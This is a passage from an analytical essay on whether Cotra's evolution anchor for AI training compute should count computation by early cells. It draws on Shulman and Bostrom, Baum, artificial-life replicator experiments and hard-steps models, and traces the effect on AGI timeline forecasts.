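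Converting the shares into bits gives a rough idea of how much early evolution contributed to humans. About 1 percent of the human genome, or around 30 million letters, codes for proteins, and it can hold 60 million bits. If 27 percent of it is as old as the first animals, that part can hold about 16 million bits (2 megabytes), and if 68 percent is, 41 million bits (5 megabytes). These figures leave out the DNA that controls genes, which is harder to date. Peck and Waxman note that mutations do harm in at least 7 percent of the human genome, so most of the DNA that selection protects is outside the protein-coding part.

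### Why a small result can take a large search

The length of an answer is a poor guide to the work needed to find it. The results of pre-neural evolution would fit on one or a few old floppy disks, but their small size is not evidence that it was a minor achievement.

A 128-bit cryptographic key, for example, takes up only 16 bytes. If the only way to find it is to try one key after another, the search takes 2^127 attempts on average, or 1.7 × 10^38. At 1,000 operations per attempt, that is 1.7 × 10^41 operations, more than Cotra's total for all nervous systems.

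The search takes so many attempts because a nearly correct key works no better than a completely wrong one. If a faulty lock revealed how many bits of each attempt were right, a thief could change one bit at a time, keep the changes that helped, and find the key in at most 129 attempts. The key would be just as long, but finding it would take about 10^36 times fewer attempts.

Evolution probably faced both kinds of problem. When each small change helps a little, selection can accumulate changes quickly, as in MacKay's model. When several changes are useless until all are present, the search is more like guessing a key. If a particular change to one letter happens once in a billion cell divisions, two particular changes happen together once in 10^18 divisions, and five together once in 10^45. About 10^39 to 10^40 cells have ever lived. Changing five letters together, which hold ten bits, could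 therefore require at least 100,000 times as many cells as have ever lived, while gradual selection could add ten bits in ten generations.

Real cells often have easier routes. A harmless mutation can spread by chance before a second mutation makes it useful. Many different sequences can also do the same job, so evolution only has to find one of them. Multicellularity evolved so often that it must have been easy for many lineages to evolve. The difficulty of evolving the genetic code is harder to judge, because nobody knows how many failed attempts came before it.

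## Which of this work should be added to the estimate

How much of the cells' work to include depends on what the estimate measures. A total for the work that living things performed should include all of it. An estimate of the compute needed to simulate evolution should include a large but uncertain part. An estimate of the compute an engineer who already has computers would still need to produce intelligence should include very little, mostly from the way genomes control the growth of a body and a brain.

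### The case for adding nothing

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) ask whether engineers could produce human-level AI by running artificial evolution on computers. They point out that computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the molecules that supply a cell with energy. Evolving those molecules may have taken a large part of all the selection in evolution's history. They also consider a view they attribute to DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, that the insights that matter for AI lie in the structure of nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. Legg argued in 2008 that people could repeat evolution's progress in far less time and with far less compute, though he accepted that matching evolution's full computation was out of reach.

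Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* applies the same reasoning to multicellular life. Engineers don't have to design a body made of cells, because they already have computers. If they want artificial creatures to have bodies, they can give them virtual ones from the start.

Leaving out early life removes most of the trials. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of bacteria and archaea at 4 to 6 × 10^30, about 500 billion times the number of insects (10^19). They then estimate the compute needed to simulate neurons alone. If every insect has 100,000 neurons and other animals together have about nine times as many as all insects, there are 10^25 neurons in the world. Simulating one takes between about 1 and 10^10 FLOP/s, depending on the detail, so simulating all of them for a billion years takes between 3 × 10^41 and 4 × 10^51 FLOP. (They say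 a machine would need 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s to finish in a year, but their inputs give 10^34 at the lower end.) The bottom of the range is close to Cotra's 10^41.

Engineers could probably produce intelligence with less compute than evolution used, because natural selection is an inefficient way to get it. Much of selection acts on other traits, such as immune systems that have to keep up with parasites. The same lethal mutations occur again and again. In a very dangerous environment, animals may die before learning does them any good. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste could reduce the compute needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that nobody knows which. A reduction of 25 orders can't apply to Cotra's total, because it would leave 10^16 FLOP, a ten-millionth of what it took to train AlphaStar to play one video game. A reduction that large is possible only if the neural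 total is near the top of the range.

This argument is mostly convincing for estimates of the unavoidable compute. It doesn't justify leaving cells out of estimates of the work performed or of a replay, because the ancestors of animals did need an energy supply.

This argument is weakest on the neuron itself. Shulman and Bostrom concede that early neurons might have had a hidden design feature that was extraordinarily hard to find, and that today's models of single neurons, though they predict a lot, might still lack something subtle. The common ancestor of octopuses and humans might also have had some obscure genetic mechanism that made large brains possible later. If either is true, engineers would have to find the missing piece, which could have evolved before neurons.

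### The case for adding the organisation of the genome

The physicist Eric Baum thinks that some early discoveries matter for AI because they turned evolution into a better search. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes the argument at length from Baum's 2004 book *What is Thought?*

Baum treats DNA as a program and asks how evolution could have found it. He guesses that about 10^35 creatures lived in the process that led to humans. If each creature tested one program, an exhaustive search could cover every program up to about 116 bits long. But he puts the program in human DNA at about 80 million bits. Counting each of the 10^39 to 10^40 cells that ever lived as a trial would raise the limit only to 133 bits at most. Evolution must therefore have searched much more efficiently. As an illustration, Baum imagines a method that finds the best program of n bits after n^4 trials. For 80 million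 bits, that is about 4 × 10^31 trials, which is feasible with 10^35 creatures.

Part of the explanation is hill climbing, making a small change to something that already works and keeping the change if it helps. Baum argues that evolution also got better at searching over time. His main example is the genes that control how an animal's body develops. These include the Hox genes, which help determine what grows where along the body, and *ey*, which can trigger the growth of an eye. Once such genes exist, a mutation can move, copy or enlarge a whole body part.

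A made-up case shows how much this could shorten the search. Suppose that a genome has 1,000 genes of this kind and a mutation can switch any of them on in any of 1,000 places. That gives a million possible changes, most of which can occur in one generation of a population of a few million. Many would be harmful, but each produces something organised. Changing DNA letters at random until they encoded a second eye would take far longer than the age of the universe.

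Baum's other examples include sex and the stretches of non-coding DNA inside genes, which may help recombination swap useful blocks. Palermo notes that the idea about non-coding DNA was controversial. Biologists also disagree about whether selection can favour a genome for its ability to evolve in future, as Baum thinks it does. That dispute matters little here, because later evolution would have benefited from a well-organised genome even if the organisation arose by accident.

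Timing is a bigger problem for adding billions of years of cellular computation on these grounds. Hox genes are specific to animals and appeared at around the same time as neurons. The gene networks that made them possible are older, but nobody knows how much of the earlier computation went into finding those networks rather than into other functions, such as digesting sulphur.

Baum's argument also suggests multiplying the estimate instead of adding a fixed amount to it, because a poorly organised genome makes each later step in the search for intelligence take more trials. If engineers' way of describing brains required a thousand times as many trials as an early animal's genome, Cotra's 10^41 FLOP would become 10^44, and if it required a thousandth as many, the estimate would fall to 10^38.

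### The case for adding everything

Meandering Moose argues in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* that neural operations have no "privileged position" in evolution, and that the count should include whole organisms and their surroundings. In a child's brain, each neural operation helps improve the thing that is learning, so it makes sense to count those operations and ignore the heart and the stomach. In evolution, the thing that improves is the DNA. A worm's neural operations affect its DNA's future only by helping the worm survive and reproduce, and the operations of its gut affect it in the same way.

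Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, holds a view that leads to a similar conclusion. In the interview *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2025), he describes a result by the mathematician John von Neumann. To copy itself and pass on changes, a machine needs instructions, a part that builds whatever they describe, and a part that copies them. The builder has to be a general-purpose computer. In a cell, the ribosome is the builder and DNA polymerase is the copier. Agüera y Arcas infers that life has been computing since it began, and says he is not sure that life and intelligence are different. He acknowledges that this is controversial.

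If the aim is to count the work performed, Meandering Moose is right. A rule that counts a worm's synapses but not its gut needs a justification, and natural selection doesn't provide one.

The argument also applies to the compute needed to replay evolution, but it justifies adding less than the atom-by-atom simulation that Meandering Moose proposes. A replay has to predict which organisms leave more offspring, and a worm with a bad gut will die however clever it is. But selection works only on differences, so if all the worms in a population have the same kind of ribosome, simulating the ribosome won't help predict which worms leave more offspring. A replay could replace it with a fixed rate of protein production, and simulate it in detail only when a mutation changes it. Nobody knows how often that would happen, so the compute needed for a replay remains very uncertain.

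The argument fails if the estimate is meant to measure unavoidable compute. Evolution had to run hearts and stomachs because it had no other way to test a brain. An engineer can test programs for intelligence directly and discard those that do badly, so the programs need neither. Agüera y Arcas's point is also a reason not to add early life to this estimate, because if early life discovered general-purpose computation, engineers already have it. Meandering Moose reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, doubting that AI developers will ever run into the bound, because they have working human brains to learn from.

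### Three questions to ask about each innovation

To find the unavoidable part, it helps to imagine the search that the neural tally describes. It starts with something like the first animals with neurons and spends 10^41 FLOP improving their nervous systems. Whatever those animals already had, the search gets for free. For each innovation, an estimator can ask:

1. Do computers already supply what this innovation does for a brain? If so, add nothing.
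2. If they don't, did the first animals with neurons already have it? If they didn't, add nothing, because the 10^41 FLOP already cover the period in which it evolved.
3. If they did, can engineers design or find a cheaper substitute? If so, add the cost of the substitute. If not, add the cost of repeating the evolution that produced the original.

**Ion channels.** A voltage-gated channel lets a cell respond sharply once a signal passes a threshold, and lets the signal travel. Computers already do both with transistors, so ion channels add nothing to the estimate.

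Real channels do more than apply a threshold, but engineers already know how to model them. According to Shulman and Bostrom, a very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, and the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which calculates the currents through the channels, takes 1.2 million. Cotra's figures for worms come to about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, so using the Hodgkin–Huxley model for every neuron would raise her total to about 4 × 10^45 FLOP. That would be a very large correction to the compute for running neurons, but it is not a reason to add the computation of the cells in which the channels evolved.

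**Eukaryotic cells** brought mitochondria, an internal skeleton, compartments and room for larger genomes. A computer already has a power supply, wires, separate areas of memory and plenty of storage, so none of these features needs to evolve again, even though they took life more than a billion years and may have evolved only once. Sex, which the last common ancestor of eukaryotes probably had, is a possible exception because it is a way of searching rather than a part of a neuron.

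**Gene regulation in development.** The first animals with neurons had at least a simple, compact description of a brain that produced useful new brains when changed at random. Computers don't come with one, so whether to add the work of evolving it to the estimate depends on whether engineers have a substitute that takes less compute.

Engineers have a partial equivalent of an animal's genome in the programming languages they use to describe neural networks. One line can define a type of layer and another can repeat it a hundred times. This resembles Baum's gene for building an eye, because a small change to the text makes a large and orderly change to the network. People wrote these languages without searching through billions of candidates, but nobody has shown that such descriptions are as good a starting point as a genome for finding general intelligence. Some addition to the estimate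 is reasonable, and Baum's argument suggests that it should be a multiplier on the neural search.

The same questions can be put to the other innovations:

| Innovation | Do computers supply it? | Did the first animals with neurons have it? | Substitute | Addition to the unavoidable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic code and protein synthesis | Yes, as stored programs | Yes | None needed | None |
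| Multicellular bodies | No | Yes | A virtual body | The cost of simulating that body |
| Slow chemical signals between cells | Yes, as shared variables | Yes | None needed | None, but possibly a higher cost per neuron |
| Mixing of genes by sex | Partly | Yes | Crossover between programs, or training methods that don't use evolution | Uncertain, as a multiplier |
| Large central brains | No | No | Not relevant | None, because the neural tally covers the period |

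### How easily self-copying programs appear

The best experimental evidence on substitutes that need little compute concerns the first step, the appearance of something that copies itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) reports a search for self-copying programs in a "soup" of about 131,000 (2^17) random 64-byte programs. Most runs used an extended version of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, including two that copy a byte from one place to another.

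In each round, or epoch, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program, then separated the halves and returned them to the soup. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners. The researchers set no goal and gave no reward for copying.

In 40 percent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. Running every pair for the maximum of 8,192 steps would take about 9 × 10^12 steps per run, so each takeover required at most about 2 × 10^13 steps on average, counting the runs without one. In another setup, which used the language Forth and a single long stretch of memory, good replicators generally appeared after about a minute, or 180 billion instructions. Even if each step or instruction counts as a FLOP, these totals are negligible next to 10^41 FLOP.

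The researchers thought the programs' interactions were mainly responsible. Takeovers were about as common when they turned off random mutations. Takeovers happened in only 3 of 1,000 runs that stopped after 128 epochs, so it seems that few soups contained a successful replicator from the start.

Two years later, an overlapping team revised this conclusion in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). The original experiment could detect replicators only after they had taken over, so the team used a new test that checks each program directly. The test runs the program next to random code, then runs the resulting copy next to fresh random code, and continues for five generations. A program counts as a self-replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes reliably survive.

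They then compared the soup with simply generating programs at random:

| Method | Programs tested before the first self-replicator, on average |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Programs interacting in a soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup produces | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

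Interaction beat plain random sampling by a factor of about six, but sampling from a better mix of bytes beat interaction by a factor of about 50. The number 64 helps because it makes it easier to start copying at a distance of exactly one program's length. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction isn't an unusually powerful way to search in this system. Replicators can appear without it, though they need it to spread through the soup.

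The gap between the top and bottom rows is the most useful result for the compute estimate. A little knowledge of the language made the search about 300 times shorter. Engineers can expect this kind of saving over blind evolution, and it supports Baum's view that how a search represents its candidates matters a great deal. If an equally bad representation of brains slowed Cotra's search by the same factor, 10^41 FLOP would become 3 × 10^43. This is only an illustration, because there is no evidence that the factor carries over from 64-byte programs to brains.

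The experiments provide little evidence about how hard it was for life to begin, because the computer already executed instructions and copied bytes, whereas early chemistry had to produce something that could do both. Whether replicators appear also depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, and no replicators appeared after billions of executions. Replicators are possible in SUBLEQ, since the researchers wrote a 60-byte one by hand, and a 25-byte one in a modified version of the language. When they put one of these into a soup, it often took over.

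The 25-byte program shows how much the compute needed to replay a search can differ from the compute that is unavoidable. If it were the only program that worked, a random search would need about 2^200, or 10^60, attempts to find it, but a person who understood the language wrote it directly. Other artificial-life projects also skipped the search. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how the biologist Tom Ray filled his virtual world Tierra with copies of a replicator he had designed, from which parasites and symbiosis then evolved. John Koza, by contrast, found that random search could produce self-copying programs in the language Lisp.

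None of these systems has produced anything like a developing body. The long-running Forth replicators kept changing but stayed broadly similar. Knierim and colleagues add that biology probably gets a lot of its power from recombination, and that reproducing this well in a computer is still an open problem. The evidence for a substitute that takes little compute is therefore strong for self-copying, which engineers don't need anyway, but weak for sex and development, where the answer could affect the estimate.

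### Microbes as part of an animal's surroundings

Non-neural computation continued after neurons appeared. Animals have always lived among microbes that feed, infect and decompose them. There are about 10^29 active bacteria and archaea, or 10^8 for each of the 10^21 worms in Cotra's estimate. At 10 to 1,000 FLOP/s per cell, those 10^8 microbes perform between 100,000 and 10 million times as much computation as one worm's nervous system.

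An estimate of the work performed should include these microbes. But in a replay of the evolution of nervous systems, they are better treated as part of the environment, because they matter only through their effects on animals. For a worm looking for food, the replay needs to have more bacteria in some places than in others, but it doesn't need to simulate the process that determines when each bacterium tumbles.

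The forecaster Nuño Sempere argues in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that the estimate should also include the compute needed to simulate the environment. Neurons respond to stimuli, so simulating them requires simulating what the animal encounters. A program that learns the board game Go, for example, needs a simulated board. Sempere's range for the detail required runs from Minecraft to an atmospheric simulation on a supercomputer. Even the supercomputer, at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, is 170 million times slower than Cotra's rate for all nervous systems, but the simulation's grid is far too coarse to represent the food a worm encounters.

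A rough calculation for a single worm gives a better idea of the compute needed. Suppose the simulation divides the worm's surroundings into 100 patches and tracks the amount of bacteria in each, using ten operations per patch per second. That takes 1,000 FLOP/s, a tenth of what Cotra allows for the worm's nervous system. Adding smells, temperature and neighbouring worms might raise the total to the amount allowed for the nervous system.

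Misha Yagudin, quoted by Sempere, suggests a scale for how much such errors matter. An extra 10 percent is within the precision of the estimate, extra compute equal to the original estimate is a concern, a factor of ten is a mistake, and ten orders of magnitude is a disaster. On this scale, the extra compute for a map of bacterial density is harmless, while the extra compute for simulating every microbe is much worse than a factor of ten.

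The map would leave out the evolution of the microbes themselves. Disease-causing bacteria adapt to their hosts, and a replay of evolution that held them fixed would remove a large source of selection on animals. But that selection acted mainly on immune systems, so an engineer trying to produce intelligence would omit it.

Researchers disagree about how realistic the environment has to be. Shulman and Bostrom consider a sceptic who thinks that general intelligence can evolve only in a world much like the one our ancestors lived in. Simulating such a world accurately down to the smallest physical scale would require a hopelessly large amount of compute, and using robots in the real world instead could take millions of years. They find it more plausible that an artificial environment would work better than nature, because engineers could design it to reward abstract reasoning and to get harder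 gradually. In either case, the estimate should list the environment separately. Adding the microbes' computation as well would count the same surroundings twice.

### If an early step was lucky

The compute estimates so far assume that a second run of evolution would also produce intelligence. Earth's history can't confirm this because of a selection effect. Every intelligent species finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however unlikely that was. Shulman and Bostrom compare two universes. In one, most planets with life develop intelligence, and in the other only 1 in 10^1000 do. The inhabitants of both would find that evolution had produced intelligence on their planet.

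If success depends on luck, the cost of a replay has to include the failures:

expected cost = cost of one attempt / chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose one step before neurons, such as the origin of eukaryotes, happens on only one in 1,000 planets that reach that stage. A replay of evolution would then have to run that stage about 1,000 times on average. Bacteria and archaea performed between 2 × 10^45 and 2 × 10^47 FLOP before neurons, so the expected compute for the early part would rise to as much as 2 × 10^50 FLOP. The neural part would stay at 10^41 FLOP, because only the successful run would reach it.

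A simulation also has an advantage over nature when intelligence depends on several lucky steps. If three steps each have a chance of one in 1,000, only one planet in a billion gets through all three. But a simulation can save its state after each success and restart from there, so it would need about 3,000 partial runs. This works only if the programmers can tell that a run has succeeded. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case in which the first nervous system to appear fills every niche, but has a design that can never evolve into an intelligent brain. If the programmers saved that state as a success, every later run that started from it would fail.

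Luck before neurons evolved hardly affects the amount of compute that engineers can't avoid using, because they already have computers and don't need to repeat the evolution of the first eukaryote. Luck in the design of the neuron could matter much more, because the factor for luck would then apply to the search for something that computers may not supply.

Evidence from animals limits which steps in the evolution of intelligence could have depended on extreme luck. Octopuses, crows and elephants all learn and solve problems well, but the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Complex behaviour therefore evolved several times from that starting point and can't have been extremely unlikely. This evidence can't rule out extreme luck in anything these animals inherited from their common ancestor, including neurons. If comb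 jellies turn out to have evolved neurons independently, that would be good evidence that neurons didn't depend on extreme luck either.

The conclusion also depends on an unsettled philosophical question. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample of all the observers that exist in some group. Their own existence is then no evidence of whether intelligence is easy to evolve, and they have to rely on other evidence, such as the intelligence of the octopus. Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favour theories on which more observers like them exist. Someone who at first thought the universe where intelligence evolves easily and the one where it rarely evolves were equally likely would end up considering the first 10^1000 times as likely. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to such a strong conclusion from almost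 no evidence.

### The dispute over hard steps

The main argument that evolution was lucky is based on timing. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans took about half of the Sun's lifetime to appear. He saw no reason why the average time needed to evolve intelligence should be similar to the lifetime of a star. If the average were much shorter, intelligence should have appeared earlier in Earth's history. He concluded that the average is probably much longer than a star's lifetime, and that Earth was one of the few planets where intelligence evolved in time.

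On this view, evolution had to pass through a few hard steps. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), a later paper by Carter, defines a hard step as one that was unlikely to happen in the time available. Carter's original candidates were the genetic code and the final breakthrough in the development of the brain. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) focuses on a similar pair, the genetic code and symbolic language.

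The economist Robin Hanson illustrates the consequences with a burglar who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The easiest lock takes 36 seconds on average, and the two hardest take 10 and 100 hours. Almost every burglar fails. Among those who succeed, the hard locks all took about the same time on average, because only burglars who opened all five locks within the hour are counted. For the same reason, fossil dates can't distinguish an evolutionary step that takes ten billion years on average from one that takes a trillion, so estimates of the compute needed to replay evolution could be wrong by a factor of 100.

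Timing does limit the number of hard steps. The chance of completing n of them in time t is roughly proportional to t^n. If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and intelligence appeared after 4.4 billion, the share of successful planets that would have finished at least this early is:

(4.4 / 5.5)^n

This is 21 percent for seven steps but only about 1 percent for 20. Shulman therefore estimates that there were between zero and seven steps, with probably no more than one since the first primates.

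*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) challenges the whole approach. It examines the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotic cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. These are spaced fairly evenly, as the model predicts, with an average gap of about 0.84 billion years. But the main evidence that they were improbable is that each happened only once, which can have other causes.

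Carter assumed that nothing in particular would have delayed the arrival of humans. Mills and colleagues propose an alternative with no hard steps, in which the Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for eukaryotic cells, animals and humans, and each could evolve only once the right conditions had developed. In their account, humans arrived late because the planet changed slowly. They say this alternative is testable, but they don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model.

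If they are right, a replay would take less compute for two reasons. It would need few or no failed attempts, which removes the multiplier for luck, and it could skip much of the waiting. For example, animals that breathe oxygen need an atmosphere with enough of it, and microbes took hundreds of millions of years or more to produce one. A simulation could start with the oxygen already there. But even if nine tenths of the time before neurons was waiting, skipping it would reduce the compute for that period by only one order of magnitude.

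## What the addition changes in forecasts of AI

Raising the evolution anchor from 10^41 to 10^48 FLOP would barely change the middle of Cotra's 2020 forecast. She gave this anchor 10 percent of the weight, and it was already her highest estimate, so raising it would mainly stretch the upper end of the forecast. The 10^48 figure is rounded up from the best estimate of the computation living things performed, about 4 × 10^47 FLOP for bacteria and archaea.

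### The anchor's weight in Cotra's forecast

Cotra gave each of her biological comparisons a probability of being roughly right. Three assume a neural network about as powerful as a human brain but differ in horizon length, which is roughly how long the model has to work before its trainers can tell whether a change made it better or worse.

| Basis of the estimate | Median requirement, in FLOP | Weight | Running total |
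|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain growing up | 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of up to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% | 25% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 35% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 65% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of up to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |
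| More than any of these | Not estimated | 10% | 100% |

The first figure is higher than the 10^24 FLOP that a growing brain performs because Cotra assumed that machines learn less efficiently than children and ruled out amounts of computation that companies could already afford.

The running total passes 50 percent in the fourth row, so the median is about 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Changing 10^41 to 10^48 does not affect the first five rows, so the median stays the same.

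In reality each estimate covers a range. Suppose that each one is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. (Cotra's own curves have various shapes and widths.) The combined forecast then changes as follows:

| | Evolution at 10^41 | Evolution at 10^48 |
|---|---|---|
| Median requirement | 1.1 × 10^35 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^35 FLOP |
| 80th percentile | 2 × 10^40 FLOP | 2 × 10^43 FLOP |
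| 85th percentile | 10^42 FLOP | 10^48 FLOP |
| Chance that 10^41 FLOP is enough | 82% | 77% |

The median rises by less than 10 percent, while the 85th percentile rises about a millionfold.

The result would be very different for someone who gave the evolution anchor half of the weight and the five lower estimates 40 percent between them. The median would then fall at the evolution anchor, so raising the anchor by seven orders of magnitude would raise the median by the same amount. The size of evolution's total therefore matters mainly to people who already think AI developers will have to repeat most of evolution's search.

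The effect on dates is limited too. Epoch AI gives Cotra's probability of transformative AI as about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. Raising the evolution anchor could lower each of these by at most 10 percentage points, because that is the anchor's entire weight, and probably by much less for the earlier dates. Cotra assumed that if transformative AI required more compute than the evolution anchor, it wouldn't arrive this century.

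A larger total isn't in itself evidence that AI is harder to build, because if 10^41 FLOP would be enough, 10^48 would be too. The larger figure should reduce confidence that 10^41 is enough only to the extent that engineers would have to repeat the added computation, and they can skip most of it.

Even removing the evolution anchor would change the forecast little. In his 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. A forecast that keeps only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same dates as the full mixture of anchors.

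### Seven orders of magnitude in years

For someone who does accept the evolution anchor, the difference between 10^41 and 10^48 FLOP is a delay. Its length depends on the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm needs half as much computation to reach the same result, effective compute doubles even though the hardware is the same. The delay is:

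years = log10(new total / old total) / log10(growth per year)

Alexander's review gives two annual growth rates for effective compute. Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's 2023 update of it assumed about 3.6-fold growth. In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data and found 10.7-fold growth. The increase from 10^41 to 10^48 takes about 13 years at the assumed rate (7 / 0.556) and about 7 years at the observed rate (7 / 1.03).

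| Total for evolution | Delay at 3.6-fold a year | Delay at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^43 FLOP (strict rate per cell, identical cells discounted) | 4.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 4 × 10^45 FLOP (strict rate per cell) | 8.3 years | 4.5 years |
| 4 × 10^47 FLOP (best estimate of the work performed) | 11.9 years | 6.4 years |
| 10^48 FLOP | 12.6 years | 6.8 years |

These delays apply only if the evolution anchor is right. For the whole mixture, the median requirement rises by about 0.03 orders of magnitude, a delay of three weeks at the slower rate.

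Most of the gap between the two growth rates comes from algorithms. The observed 10.7-fold growth combines a 3.6-fold increase in physical computing power with a threefold improvement in algorithms. (Cotra's assumed growth in effective compute was also 3.6-fold.) Cotra expected algorithms to improve by only about 30 percent a year. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, and wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Alexander argues that image recognition was a misleading guide because researchers had already found the easy improvements there, while much remained to be found at the frontier of AI.

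This mistake mattered far more than any plausible mistake about evolution. Davidson's model originally gave a median date of 2043 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Crox's recalculation with Epoch AI's figures gives 2030.

### Why neither growth rate will necessarily last

Growth in physical computing power depends on factories, money and electricity, and its pace has already changed. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will eventually slow to about 2.5-fold a year.

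Cotra's model included limits of this kind. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that computation would become at most about a million times cheaper, and that nobody would spend more than 1 percent of the largest country's GDP on a training run. AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP cost around $1 million, or 10^17 FLOP per dollar. A millionfold improvement would make that 10^23 FLOP per dollar, and 1 percent of US GDP is now roughly $300 billion:

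3 × 10^11 dollars × 10^23 FLOP per dollar = 3 × 10^34 FLOP

Better algorithms and economic growth would have to supply the remaining 6.5 orders of magnitude to reach the equivalent of 10^41 FLOP, or 13.5 to reach 10^48.

Energy is an even harder limit. Today's AI chips perform on the order of 10^12 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, 10^41 FLOP would take 10^29 joules, which is the energy the Earth absorbs from sunlight in 25,000 years. Performing 10^48 FLOP would take the Sun's entire output for about 80 years. More efficient chips would help, but a few years' trend is weak evidence about growth on this scale.

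Growth could also speed up, because AI now helps with AI research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it did historically, though METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. If effective compute everywhere grew by two years' worth each year, it would increase about 114-fold annually, and seven orders of magnitude would take only 3.4 years.

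### How far today's training runs are from either total

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant, according to the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov guesses there that the larger Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that a training run planned for January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27.

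A training run of 10^26 FLOP is 15 orders of magnitude below the neural tally and 22 below 10^48. At Cotra's rate, the world's nervous systems perform that much computation in ten seconds. At the rate used in the best estimate of the work performed, bacteria and archaea take about ten microseconds.

Part of this gap reflects better algorithms, since Cotra's requirements assume the methods of 2020. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, six years of progress has made them about 700 times as efficient. A run of 10^26 FLOP today would then match one of about 7 × 10^28 FLOP in 2020, which is still 12 orders of magnitude below 10^41 and 19 below 10^48. That adjusted figure is slightly above Cotra's median for the estimate based on one human brain growing up, and below all her other medians.

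Models trained with about this much compute can already do difficult technical work. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's capabilities index, scoring higher than an earlier trend predicted. They also describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a model with publicly available weights, produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from security patches that hadn't reached users yet. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration at Anthropic.

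The low training compute of language models is strong evidence that developers can produce many of the abilities people associate with intelligence using far less compute than evolution's total. It provides very little evidence about how much compute a replay of evolution would need, because the models learn from text that people wrote and so start with the results of human evolution and thousands of years of culture.

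Current models aren't yet transformative by Cotra's standard. But if a run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 2027 were enough to meet it, matching that run with 2020 algorithms would take about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. That is more than ten orders of magnitude below the neural tally, so adding another seven orders of magnitude to the tally would no longer affect the forecast date of transformative AI.

### How forecasters set the requirement now

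Forecasters used to estimate how much compute AGI would need by comparing it with the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces this method from Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted AGI by 2010, through Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg to Cotra. It describes the method's record as surprisingly good. Davidson's model and GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, set their compute requirements the same way Cotra did, so biological estimates still have some influence. With its median settings, GATE predicts AGI in 2034.

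The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind that account, now bases its estimate of the requirement on what AI systems can do. Its 2025 model starts with METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of coding tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. The model estimates how much additional effective compute would extend the trend to full automation of coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two alternatives, one based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and the other on revenue. They prefer the first, partly because nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to full automation.

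In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's assessment of Anthropic to forecast a superhuman AI researcher. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods give these dates:

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extending the trend in AI's judgement about research | July to September 2027 |
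| Extending staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
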